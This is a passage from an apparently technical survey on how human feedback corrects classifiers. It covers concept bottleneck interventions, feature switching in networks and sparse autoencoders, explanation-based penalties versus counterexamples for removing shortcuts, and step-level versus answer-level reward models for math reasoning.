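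A related problem is leakage, in which a concept's value carries information about something else. Each estimate is a number, not just a yes or no, so it can come to encode a second signal during training. The skin classifier might give regular borders an estimate of 0.20 on bare skin and 0.10 beside a coloured patch, and the final stage could learn to use the difference. The diagnosis would then depend on the patch even though the patch is not a listed concept, and a dermatologist who checked every item would find nothing to reject. Some designers add a direct connection from the image to the answer to make up for missing concepts. Koh and colleagues warn that this connection may also carry information about the listed concepts, in which case changing one estimate no longer isolates that concept's effect.

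#### Which concept to ask about first

An expert won't check 112 attributes for every bird, so the order of the questions matters. Koh and colleagues used one fixed order for all the X-rays and a random order for the birds, where they suspect that many of the questions were irrelevant. A better rule might be to ask about the concept whose true value is likely to change the total most. If the estimate p is also the probability that the concept is present, the expected size of the change is

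2 × |weight| × p × (1 − p)

In the skin example this gives 0.64 for the border, 0.27 for the veil and 0.18 for the colours, so the user is asked about the border first. The rule works badly when the network is confidently wrong, because p × (1 − p) is then close to zero and the user is never asked about the error.

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compares several ways of choosing which concepts to ask the user about. It finds that their performance varies considerably with the effort a question takes, how the model was trained and the type of data. No rule has become standard, and *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still describes the field as lacking a principled approach.

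#### Making a correction last

*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory of past mistakes and their corrections, so that an expert's correction can also help with later cases. When a new case resembles a remembered mistake, the system applies the old correction without asking again. If the next lesion looks enough like the first to the network, the system also sets its border estimate to 1. The stored correction overrides the estimate without changing the underlying weights, and the benefit depends on how well the system recognises similar cases. The paper suggests that using several similar mistakes instead of one could make the method more robust.

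A user can also reject a concept for a whole class, not just for a single input such as an X-ray with no bone spur. For example, "cats have nothing to do with keyboards" applies to every photograph. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) made this kind of rejection possible for networks that were not designed with concepts. The method finds directions in a trained network's internal representation that correspond to concept names, then fits a simple set of weights from those concepts to the answer. Rejecting a concept for a class sets its weight for that class to zero.

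In a user study, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers edited models for nine tasks, each with a built-in shortcut. In one task, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat, but the test photographs did not. Participants looked at the ten concepts that counted most towards the affected class and deleted those that made no sense, without knowing what the shortcut was or how accurate the model was. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts per task in 34 seconds.

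| Treatment | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| No editing | 62.0% |
| Deleting the same number of concepts at random | 60.4% |
| Deleting the concepts that participants chose | 71.9% |
| Deleting the best choices, using test data | 74.0% |
| Retraining on test-like data | 82.4% |

The random deletions show that the gain came from the participants' choices and not just from having fewer concepts. Participants also came close to the best result possible through deletion. All 30 participants improved the models on average, but only eight did so in every task. The figures cover only the class with the shortcut, so they don't show whether the edits harmed the other classes.

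Deletion works less well when the model has little else to rely on. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to reject concepts in two kinds of model: the post-hoc type and PIP-Net, whose concepts are typical patches from the training images. Their main benchmark was Waterbirds, in which most training photographs show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. The table gives accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst.

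| Treatment | PIP-Net | Post-hoc model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Rejected concepts removed | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Removed, then retrained on the same photographs | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Removed, then retrained with Enouen and Galhotra's method | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Removal helped PIP-Net a little but seriously damaged the post-hoc model. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because the post-hoc model had only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, and relied mostly on background concepts rather than the useful ones. Ordinary retraining allowed it to use different concepts, but the background still predicted the label in the photographs, so the model replaced "beach", "harbor" and "lake" with "water", and "forest" and "tree" with "bamboo".

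The paper's own method, CBDebug, uses the rejected concepts to change the training data. It measures how strongly each photograph shows those concepts, then reweights the photographs so that the concepts no longer predict the label. For example, a dataset might have 50 waterbirds, 45 on water and five on land, and 50 landbirds with the proportions reversed. If bird and background were unrelated, each combination would have 25 photographs. A waterbird on water therefore gets a weight of 25 ÷ 45, or 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 25 ÷ 5, or 5. CBDebug also makes counterexamples by mixing images of the rejected concepts into photographs that fit the shortcut.

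This turns a few yes-or-no answers about concepts into an instruction about every training photograph. The results vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points for the post-hoc model on Waterbirds. When a language model gave the answers in place of people, the method raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

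### Features inside the network

Most networks have learned features rather than named concepts, but a person can try to work out what each feature responds to. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) designed *FIND* to give this task to non-experts for text classifiers. Their networks have 30 features, each of which detects certain phrases of two to four words. For each feature, FIND displays a word cloud of the phrases in the training texts that activate it most. One cloud contains "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

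The user says which class, if any, the cloud is relevant to, and FIND compares the answer with the class that the feature actually supports. A cloud full of love would make sense as evidence that a review is positive. It would be a fault if the feature counted towards negative reviews, or if the task were to sort products into categories. Users therefore don't need to know anything about networks. To switch off feature number i, FIND uses a grid of ones and zeros, Q, in the final step of the calculation:

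p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

Here f holds the strengths of the features in a text, W their weights for each class, and b a constant for each class. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries of W and Q, and softmax converts the totals into probabilities. Setting column i of Q to zero removes feature i's influence on every class and every future text. FIND then retrains the weights of the remaining features on the original data, while Q and the features stay fixed. Teso and colleagues class this as a hard constraint, unlike an explanation loss, because no amount of training data can bring the feature back. Other features could still take over its role, as "water" did for "beach".

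Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues collected ten answers to each question from crowdworkers. Their tests included classifiers trained on biased data and classifiers applied to texts unlike their training data, such as a network trained on clothing reviews and then tested on music reviews. They report that switching off the features people rejected improved the classifiers in both situations.

Large language models are harder to inspect because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), human evaluators in experiments could interpret these features far more easily than the raw activity.

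Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to repair a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. In the training biographies, gender and profession went together, so the labels could not show which of the two the classifier should use. The method, SHIFT, has three main steps:

1. Find the features that influence the classifier's output.
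2. Inspect each one and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant ones.

The researchers judged 55 features to be irrelevant, including some that promote language associated with women. Switching off all 55 removed nearly all of the classifier's dependence on gender. This worked as well as switching off the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, which the researchers identified using a set of biographies where gender and profession were independent. Their own judgements didn't require that data. But they made those judgements themselves, knowing that gender was the problem.

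Later versions of SHIFT have mostly removed the human judge. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turns the method into a benchmark for autoencoders on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. It selects features by their connection with the unwanted attribute, then uses a language model to judge which of them are interpretable. Scores with and without the interpretability check correlate at 0.81, so the initial selection largely determines the scores. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeats the biography test with autoencoders specialised in rare concepts and also reduces the dependence on gender. It picks the features automatically using the balanced biographies, trying between 1 and 200 of them. Both studies support the idea that switching off features changes behaviour. They provide little evidence on whether users can choose the right features, because their selection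 methods use information about the shortcut that a user's judgement was supposed to replace.

The biography classifier needed 55 rejections, and a more recent result suggests that rejecting a single feature may achieve very little. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines eight features of a network that identifies aircraft. Suppressing a feature at the point in the image where it was strongest had almost no effect. Suppressing it everywhere in the image had slightly more effect but changed no predictions. The features did pick out relevant parts of the images, but the evidence for each answer was spread over many features and many places. A user could therefore have a good reason to reject one of these features and still see no difference in the predictions.

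### What makes a yes or no effective

Words, bottleneck concepts and FIND's features all meet the basic condition for a direct edit, because the model computes with them. The failures show that the user's answer must also apply beyond the example shown, which a corrected concept value does not, and that the rest of the model must not be able to supply the same information by another route. Yuksekgonul and colleagues demonstrated the problem of another route after they added a direct connection from the network's internal representation to its output, to recover accuracy that the concepts had lost. In a separate test with a known shortcut, deleting the shortcut's concept and rescaling the remaining weights improved accuracy by 9.3 points without the connection but by only 5.8 with it. They attribute the difference to information about the shortcut that remained in the direct connection.

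Before asking for feedback, developers can switch off a word, concept or feature, or a group of them, and count how many predictions change. If none do, no predictions will change when a user rejects the same item or group either, and the developers should look for a larger group to ask about. This check works on unlabelled data. It can't show whether the model will find a substitute during retraining. Testing for that requires cases where the shortcut no longer holds.

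A model has no part that a user can switch on or off for a region of a photograph or a sentence of written reasoning, so it usually has to be trained on the user's judgement of either before that judgement can affect later cases.

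## When users correct a highlight, should they mark what to ignore or what to use?

A user who finds shading on the coloured patch can erase it (spurious-region feedback) or paint shading onto the lesion (missing-region feedback). Erasing has worked better in experiments, mainly because painting can lead a model to use the lesion while it still uses the patch. But how the training program uses the marks matters at least as much. It can penalise the model for using a region, reward it for using one, or create new training images in which the region has changed.

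### Two cues that always agree

Consider a classifier with only two inputs, shape and patch. Each is +1 if it points to a benign lesion and −1 if it points to a malignant one. The classifier computes

score = (shape weight × shape) + (patch weight × patch)

and training aims for a score of 1 on benign lesions and −1 on malignant ones. If the cues agree in every training image, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the labels perfectly. Most training methods also favour small weights, usually by penalising the sum of their squares, and that sum is smallest at 0.5 and 0.5. The last column of the table shows the score for a benign lesion whose patch cue points the wrong way.

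| Training | Shape weight | Patch weight | Score when the patch reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Strong penalty on using the patch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward for ranking shape above patch | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Counterexample with the patch reversed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty adds λ × (patch weight)² to the quantity that training minimises. If the preference for small weights has strength 1, the best patch weight is 1 ÷ (2 + λ). It falls from 0.5 without a penalty to 0.1 at λ = 8, and approaches 0 as λ grows.

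The reward requires only that shape have a larger weight than the patch. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 satisfy it, so it does not lower the patch's weight any further. The resulting score of 0.2 has the correct sign, but a little noise in either cue could reverse it.

The counterexample is a benign lesion with the patch cue set to −1. To fit it, the shape weight minus the patch weight must equal 1. To fit the original images, the two weights must also sum to 1, so the shape weight must be 1 and the patch weight 0.

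Real networks may rely on the shortcut more heavily than this. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to prefer a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier, and very large models may memorise the training examples that lack the shortcut. If the weights were 0.2 for shape and 0.8 for the patch, the reversed lesion would score −0.6 and the classifier would call it malignant.

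### Penalising what the model should ignore

To extend the penalty to deep networks, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, applied it to the gradients, the network's sensitivity to each pixel. The user's marks form a mask A, in which A_nd is 1 if pixel d of image n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

−Σ y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ θ_i²

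The first term is the ordinary loss for wrong answers, where ŷ_nk is the probability the network gives to class k and y_nk is 1 for the correct class. The middle term, the explanation loss, is zero if changing the marked pixels would not affect the output. Unmarked images add nothing to it. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small.

Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients in relevant areas, but saw two problems. A network that is confident about an image should have small gradients even on the right pixels, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. For irrelevant pixels, the target is zero. Ross and colleagues also chose to penalize gradients on the marked pixels rather than delete those pixels, because people's masks can be imprecise. With a penalty, a network can still use a wrongly marked region if doing so improves its fit to the labels enough.

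The penalty strength λ₁ is hard to choose because ordinary validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the explanation loss is about as large as the loss for wrong answers. In their tests, missing the right value by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far stronger penalty reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

"Right for the Right Reasons" introduced the handwritten digits with grey squares that later benchmarks adopted. Its network scored 96% on ordinary digits but only 55% when the squares' shades no longer matched the digits. Penalising the network for relying on the squares restored the ordinary accuracy. The method also worked on a table of medical records with flower measurements added as a shortcut.

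A few masks can be enough to change which rule a network learns. On the tiny coloured images with two interchangeable rules, the network always learned the rule about the corners when it was trained without masks. Masking the corners in about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, made it learn the other rule. Only 50 masked images were needed when every small training batch included some of them.

The same penalty can also handle missing-region feedback, if the program penalises everything outside the area the user marks as valid. With masks over all pixels except the corners, the network needed fewer than 100 images to reach 95% accuracy, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Masking the corners instead lowered accuracy when there were few images, perhaps because the remaining rule is harder to learn.

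Ross and colleagues also found a way to avoid drawing masks. Their program trains a network, finds the pixels with the largest gradients, penalises large gradients at those pixels while training a second network, and repeats. An expert then picks the network with the best reasons. On the digits, the second network matched the accuracy of one trained without squares, though some later networks used the squares again.

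### Rewarding the use of valid regions

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used missing-region feedback to improve a network that answers questions about photographs. Such networks often guess from the question's wording, such as by answering "yellow" to any question about the colour of bananas. The feedback came from an earlier project that showed people a blurred photograph and a question, and recorded which parts they sharpened to answer it. These records covered about 6% of the questions.

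The method, human importance-aware network tuning (HINT), has four steps:

1. Divide the photograph into regions, most of them around objects.
2. Give each region a human score, equal to the average attention inside it divided by the sum of the averages inside and outside.
3. Give each region a network score α, the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features.
4. Compare the two rankings, and penalise every pair of regions that the network puts in the wrong order.

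The loss is

Σ |α_r′ − α_r| + λ × (ordinary loss)

where the sum runs over pairs in which people ranked region r higher but the network ranked r′ higher. Selvaraju and colleagues used rankings because human scores lie between 0 and 1 while gradients can take any value. The loss therefore has the same weakness as the reward in the two-cue example, since it disappears once the order is right, however much the network still uses the wrong region.

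Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 46.7% on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the most common answers differ between training and test questions, so guessing from the wording fails. On the standard dataset, it rose from 62.9% to 63.4%. Most of the gain on VQA-CP came from yes/no questions, which improved from 45.2% to 67.3%, while questions about numbers became slightly worse. Later control experiments produced similar gains without making the network rely more on the right regions.

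The choice of explanation strongly affected accuracy. The network's attention step assigns a weight to each region before the later layers compute the answer. Training those weights to match people's rankings left accuracy at 39.4%. The later layers may not use the regions with high weights, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that attention was a poor guide to what the network used. They hid regions one at a time and ranked them by the effect on the answer. That ranking correlated at 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

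HINT also changed highlights much more than it changed captions. In a network that describes photographs, the correlation between its highlights and the objects named in the caption rose from about 0.01 to 0.17. A standard score for caption quality rose from 0.90 to 0.92 on test photographs that combined objects in unfamiliar ways, but fell from 1.06 to 1.04 on the standard test.

### Turning corrections into counterexamples

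An explanation loss works only if the program can compute how the explanation changes with the network's parameters. Teso and Kersting's system CAIPI avoids this restriction by putting the correction into the training data. For each part of the input that the user calls irrelevant, CAIPI makes c copies of the example, changes that part in each copy and keeps the label. The new value can be random, a chosen alternative, or a value from another example of the same class. The last option helps only if the part varies within the class.

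Counterexamples work with any classifier and any kind of highlight, because making one requires only knowing which part of the input to change. Teso and Kersting tested them on pictures of clothing after adding grey squares to the pictures. Accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% with one counterexample for each training image. The gradient penalty reached 85%, and using several counterexamples per image did better than that.

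Grey squares are easy to replace, but changing a patch in a photograph of skin requires software that can fill the gap convincingly. A poor replacement may leave traces that the model uses as a new shortcut.

### Six methods on the same images

Friedrich and colleagues compared the three approaches on images of digits and clothing with grey squares, and on the ISIC skin images. Their four penalties each constrain a different kind of explanation: gradients; Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse highlight from a late layer of the network; influence functions, which estimate how changing a training image would change the model; and contextual decomposition, which separates a marked region's contribution from everything else's. The table shows accuracy on test images where the shortcut no longer helps.

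| Training | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Penalty using influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| Reward (HINT) | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
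| No feedback, trained without squares | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |

On clothing images, the gradient penalty and counterexamples removed nearly all the harm caused by the squares, but the reward removed none. This fits the two-cue example, but it is weaker evidence against missing-region feedback than it seems. The benchmark replaces HINT's ranking with the squared difference between the highlight and the user's mask, which in principle also discourages shading outside the object. When Friedrich and colleagues supplied only half of each mask, the reward raised accuracy by 21 points, so its failure with complete masks probably means the method is unstable or badly tuned.

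Friedrich and colleagues chose the strength of each explanation loss by the model's accuracy on the test images, which a developer without shortcut-free images could not do. The best strengths ranged from 0.1 to 1,000,000, and for the reward used alone they were 1,000 on digits and 0.1 on clothing. The table therefore shows roughly what each method can achieve under favourable conditions.

No method improved accuracy on the skin images. However, the test images contained no patches, because the researchers had removed the benign images with patches and the archive has no malignant ones with patches. The test would therefore show a gain if the uncorrected classifier had treated the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer, but it could not show the more dangerous error of calling a malignant lesion benign because there is a patch beside it. Nauta and colleagues tested for that error by pasting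 patches into malignant images.

#### Highlights that improve more than behaviour

The wrong-reason scores, which measure how much of the forbidden area a highlight still covers, did fall on the skin images. Penalising Grad-CAM reduced the Grad-CAM score from 35% to 1%. But LIME highlights, which the training had not used, still covered 35% of the patches, down from 64%. In general, scores fell most proportionally for the explanation method that the training had constrained. On the clothing images, the gradient penalty reduced the gradient score from 25% to zero, but the Grad-CAM score only from 35% to 24%.

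A lower Grad-CAM score did not always go with better behaviour. On clothing, the network trained with the Grad-CAM penalty had a score of 5% and an accuracy of 78.6%, while the one trained on counterexamples had a score of 24% and an accuracy of 87.7%. Anyone choosing between the two by their Grad-CAM highlights would have picked the less accurate network. A fairer check uses an explanation method that was not used in training, along with a test in which the shortcut changes.

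#### Few, incomplete and misplaced masks

On the digits, the gradient penalty needed only a few dozen corrections, while counterexamples needed considerably more. This is probably because each counterexample is one image among 60,000, nearly all of which still contain the shortcut, whereas a developer can strengthen a penalty. But counterexamples take less computing. Training with them took about twice as long as training without feedback, compared with five times as long for the gradient penalty and 13 times as long for the one using influence functions.

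Friedrich and colleagues also varied the quality of the masks. Incomplete masks covered half of the correct area, and arbitrary masks covered a small rectangle at the edge of the picture that contained neither the square nor the clothing. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on the clothing images.

| Training | Correct masks | Incomplete masks | Arbitrary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
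| Penalty on gradients | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| Penalty using influence functions | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| Reward (HINT) | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| Counterexamples | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

Counterexamples are nearly useless when the mask covers only half of the square, because the other half has the same shade and identifies the class just as well. The gradient penalty kept most of its benefit even then. This kind of network applies the same filters across the whole picture, so reducing its response to one half of the square probably reduces its response to the other half too.

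The penalty on contextual decomposition gained 12.2 points from masks with no useful information, about two thirds of what it gained from correct masks. On the digits, it gained 17.8 points from arbitrary masks and 18.2 from correct ones. Most of the improvement therefore can't come from what the user marked, though it would have seemed to if only correct masks had been tested. Influence functions have the opposite problem, because a careless user could ruin the model.

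In another test, Friedrich and colleagues let each network learn the shortcut for 50 rounds of training before they introduced any feedback. The networks still recovered with four of the six methods, but not with the penalties on influence functions and contextual decomposition. Developers can therefore sometimes correct a trained model without starting again.

### A direct comparison of the two kinds of mark

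Friedrich and colleagues used a different loss for each kind of mark, so we cannot tell from their results which effects came from the marks and which from the loss. In *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022) tried to isolate the effect of the marks by using the same network and a Grad-CAM loss for both kinds. They tested two versions of the clothing images, one with a grey square in a random corner and one with the square in a fixed place for each class. The masks were computer-generated outlines of the squares or the clothing.

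Overlap in the table is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the highlight and the true outline, divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the two don't overlap.

| Squares | Feedback | Overlap with clothing | Overlap with square | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random corner | None | 0.27 | 0.05 | 87.65% |
| | Missing region | 0.44 | 0.03 | 85.20% |
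| | Spurious region | 0.65 | 0.02 | 85.53% |
| Fixed by class | None | 0.21 | 0.04 | 88.00% |
| | Missing region | 0.44 | 0.03 | 84.50% |
| | Spurious region | 0.70 | 0.04 | 86.21% |

Hagos and colleagues conclude that marking what to ignore is more valuable than marking what to use. It moved the highlights further onto the clothing in both versions, but both kinds of feedback made the classifier less accurate. With random corners, accuracy after the two kinds of feedback differed by only 0.33 points, which could be due to chance in the choice of 10,000 test images. The paper reports one network for each condition, so readers can't tell how much the results vary from run to run.

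The larger problem is that the squares had hardly misled the original network. Its highlight barely touched them, and it scored 87.65% without feedback, compared with 58.3% in Friedrich and colleagues' benchmark and 48% in Teso and Kersting's experiment. The paper does not say whether the test images broke the link between square and class. If they kept it, a network that stopped using the shortcut would lose accuracy, so the small drops could mean the feedback worked. The experiment therefore shows how the two kinds of marks affect highlights, but not which better removes a shortcut.

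The paper also does not explain how it converts marks on the clothing for use in its loss. The formula penalises shading wherever the mask is 1, which suits marks on a square, but marks on the clothing need the opposite treatment. Feedback on spurious regions may have done better partly because the loss was designed for it.

Computer-generated masks can show how well a training method works when the marks are perfect, but not whether people would notice the square or how accurately they would outline it. Artificial squares are also unusually easy to reject because they never overlap the object and contain nothing useful. In a photograph of skin, the area around a lesion may contain both a shortcut and evidence that a dermatologist would want to keep.

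### When marking one shortcut is not enough

The main argument for missing-region feedback is that users cannot reject a shortcut they haven't seen. Suppose the dark corners of the skin photographs are a third cue that also agrees with the diagnosis throughout training. A strong penalty on the patch leaves shape and corners with weights of 0.5 each. If the relationship between the corners and the diagnosis then reverses, the score is 0 again. Adding a reward for ranking shape first can raise it to 0.2. If the program instead penalises everything outside the lesion, the weights become 1 for shape and 0 for both shortcuts, including the one the user never noticed.

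Friedrich and colleagues discovered the dark corners after applying the gradient penalty, whereas the reward moved the highlights onto the lesion more reliably. They recommend combining both kinds of feedback and giving more weight to the kind the user is surer about.

Penalising everything outside an outline removes useful context along with the shortcuts, and it has no effect on a shortcut inside the outline. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) met the second problem in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, where they trained networks to label people in ordinary photographs as male or female. They used existing outlines of each person as simulated feedback. The outlines included clothes, so the corrections could stop a network from using the background but not from relying on clothing.

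They compared the gradient penalty, counterexamples with altered backgrounds, and the two combined. The table lists the uncorrected network, then the most accurate version from each method, then the version with the best highlight overall.

| Training | Overlap of highlight with person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.316 | 74.6% |
| Penalty | 0.356 | 72.4% |
| Counterexamples, one per photograph | 0.343 | 75.4% |
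| Combination, one counterexample per photograph | 0.463 | 74.9% |
| Counterexamples, five per photograph | 0.502 | 66.1% |

The combination improved the highlight considerably without lowering accuracy, but the version with the best highlight lost more than eight points of accuracy. The 0.8-point gain from single counterexamples is about two photographs in a test set of 257. More importantly, the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, so a change in accuracy doesn't show whether the network stopped using a shortcut.

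Correcting photographs that the network classified correctly and confidently worked better in most cases than correcting those it was unsure about. This fits Nauta and colleagues' observation that their classifier was highly confident about benign images with patches.

### Recent work on vision models

Developers now often adapt a large pretrained network to their own images, but this does not reliably remove shortcuts. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) studied a component of such a network that responds to the text printed in the corners of chest X-rays. The component relied on the text in 123 of the test images. It still did so in 122 of them after further training of the last two layers, and in 121 after further training of the whole network. If hospitals print their annotations consistently, the text helps to predict the label, so more training on the same labels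 can reinforce the network's reliance on it.

Dembinsky and colleagues provide the most direct recent comparison of penalties and changed data, using a benchmark with shortcuts in a small area, in the background and across the whole image. Using people's marks to alter the training images raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points, and worked best when the program could separate the shortcut from the relevant object. Penalties that constrain the explanation raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of the highlight on the marked evidence by up to 14 points. In Friedrich and colleagues' clothing test, which used grey squares as shortcuts, the best penalty slightly outperformed counterexamples, so those results may not carry over to more varied shortcuts.

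One response is to improve the penalty's signal. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, argue that highlights are too unreliable to optimise directly. Their objective discourages the shortcut and makes the explanation more stable. They find that the quality of the marks matters more than the quantity, which suggests checking a small set carefully before collecting a large one. Other researchers try to avoid human masks because drawing them is expensive. *From Attribution to Action*, a 2025 paper on aligning predictions with explanations, warns that these methods often add settings to tune and lack theoretical analysis.

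Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, replaced the drawing with a yes-or-no question:

1. An image generator alters a photograph until the classifier changes its answer, for instance from "smiling" to "not smiling".
2. A person compares the two versions and judges whether the relevant feature has really changed.
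3. If the face still smiles and only a copyright tag has changed, the altered photograph joins the training data with its original label.
4. The program retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

The person does not have to know about the shortcut in advance or find it in a highlight, because the generator produces an image on which a network that uses the shortcut makes a mistake. The method can also correct shortcuts that have no location in the image. In one test, a classifier had to distinguish two stages of follicles in rat ovaries by their layers of cells, but follicles at the later stage are usually also larger. A highlight on the follicle would look right whether the network used the layers or the size, and the user would have no region to erase. With an altered image that changes only the size, the user can see which of the two the network uses.

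The table gives accuracy averaged over four groups (each class with and without the shortcut). The penalty, a recent one, acts on the network's internal representation of the shortcut instead of on pixels.

| Task | No correction | Penalty | Generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square (shortcut: background) | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling (shortcut: copyright tag) | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
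| Blond hair (shortcut: gender) | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue samples (shortcut: hospital) | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of follicles (shortcut: size) | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Counterexamples worked better than the penalty in four of the five comparisons, even though the penalty was applied with perfect information about which images contained the shortcut. But in most of these experiments the judge was another network, trained on data without the artificial shortcut. Bender and colleagues used human judges only on the simple squares. People's answers improved the classifier there, though less than the network's did, while random answers reduced its accuracy to chance. The improvement therefore came from the judgements and not just from more varied images.

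The generator matters as much as the judge, because the user has nothing to reject if the generator never changes the shortcut. With one older generator, the classifier of squares stayed at 51.1%, and with another, the cancer classifier fell to 48.4%.

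## Is judging each step of a model's reasoning better than judging its answer?

Judging each step is better for finding where a model's reasoning goes wrong. Its advantage in producing right answers is smaller and less consistent. Since 2025, developers have trained leading reasoning models mainly by checking their final answers.

A school buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils, gives away 30 pencils and divides the rest equally between two classes. Each class then loses 7. How many pencils does each class have left? The problem takes four steps, and the answer is 50. The two solutions below make the same mistake in the second step.

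| Step | Solution A | Solution B | Step label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 24 = 144 | 6 × 24 = 144 | Right |
| 2 | 144 − 30 = 124 | 144 − 30 = 124 | Wrong |
| 3 | 124 ÷ 2 = 62 | 124 ÷ 2 = 57 | Not judged |
| 4 | 62 − 7 = 55 | 57 − 7 = 50 | Not judged |
| Answer label | Wrong | Right | |

The answer label for A shows that there is an error, but not which step contains it. B is labeled correct because a second error cancels the first. Step labels mark the first step right and the second wrong in both solutions. People usually stop marking at the first error, since the later steps build on it.

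### From marks to a training signal

A language model can write far more solutions than people can mark, so developers use their marks on each step to train a second model, a process reward model. It reads the problem and the solution so far, and estimates the probability that the latest step is right. An outcome reward model learns from labels for final answers and predicts whether the answer is right.

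A program can compare whole solutions by multiplying each solution's step scores to estimate the probability that every step is right. If the steps of solution A score 0.98, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95, the product is 0.08. A correct solution with scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 gets 0.87.

Developers can use these scores to choose among many solutions from the model, returning the one that scores highest. This selection improves the output but doesn't change the model. Reinforcement learning changes the model by making high-scoring steps more likely in future.

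### Two early studies that seem to disagree

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on each reasoning step with feedback on the final answer, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the model's first major mistake. The researchers discarded about 20% of the data because of unreliable annotators or ambiguous problems, and kept 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

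They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a right answer was reached with at least one wrong step. Each system in the table wrote 96 solutions per problem and chose one, either by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

| What the model learned from | How the system chose | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
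| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Learning from human-written solutions barely changed the number of wrong answers but led to far fewer faulty steps. The last two rows show that the step labels themselves added little. The process reward model also had an initial advantage, because the researchers had so few step labels that they built it from an outcome reward model.

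The outcome reward model, which was trained on answer labels, also judged steps fairly well. Its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this finding may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps may lead to good results more often.

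They also used the scores for reinforcement learning. For each step, they generated 96 candidates and kept the one that the process reward model scored highest, then trained the model to imitate the finished solutions. This lowered the model's error rate from 41.1% to 34.4% when it wrote a single solution, with no selection. Training instead on solutions chosen by an outcome reward model lowered the rate to 31.2%, and training on solutions with the right answer lowered it to 35.0%. Step labels therefore changed the model's behaviour on these problems, but no more than answer labels did.

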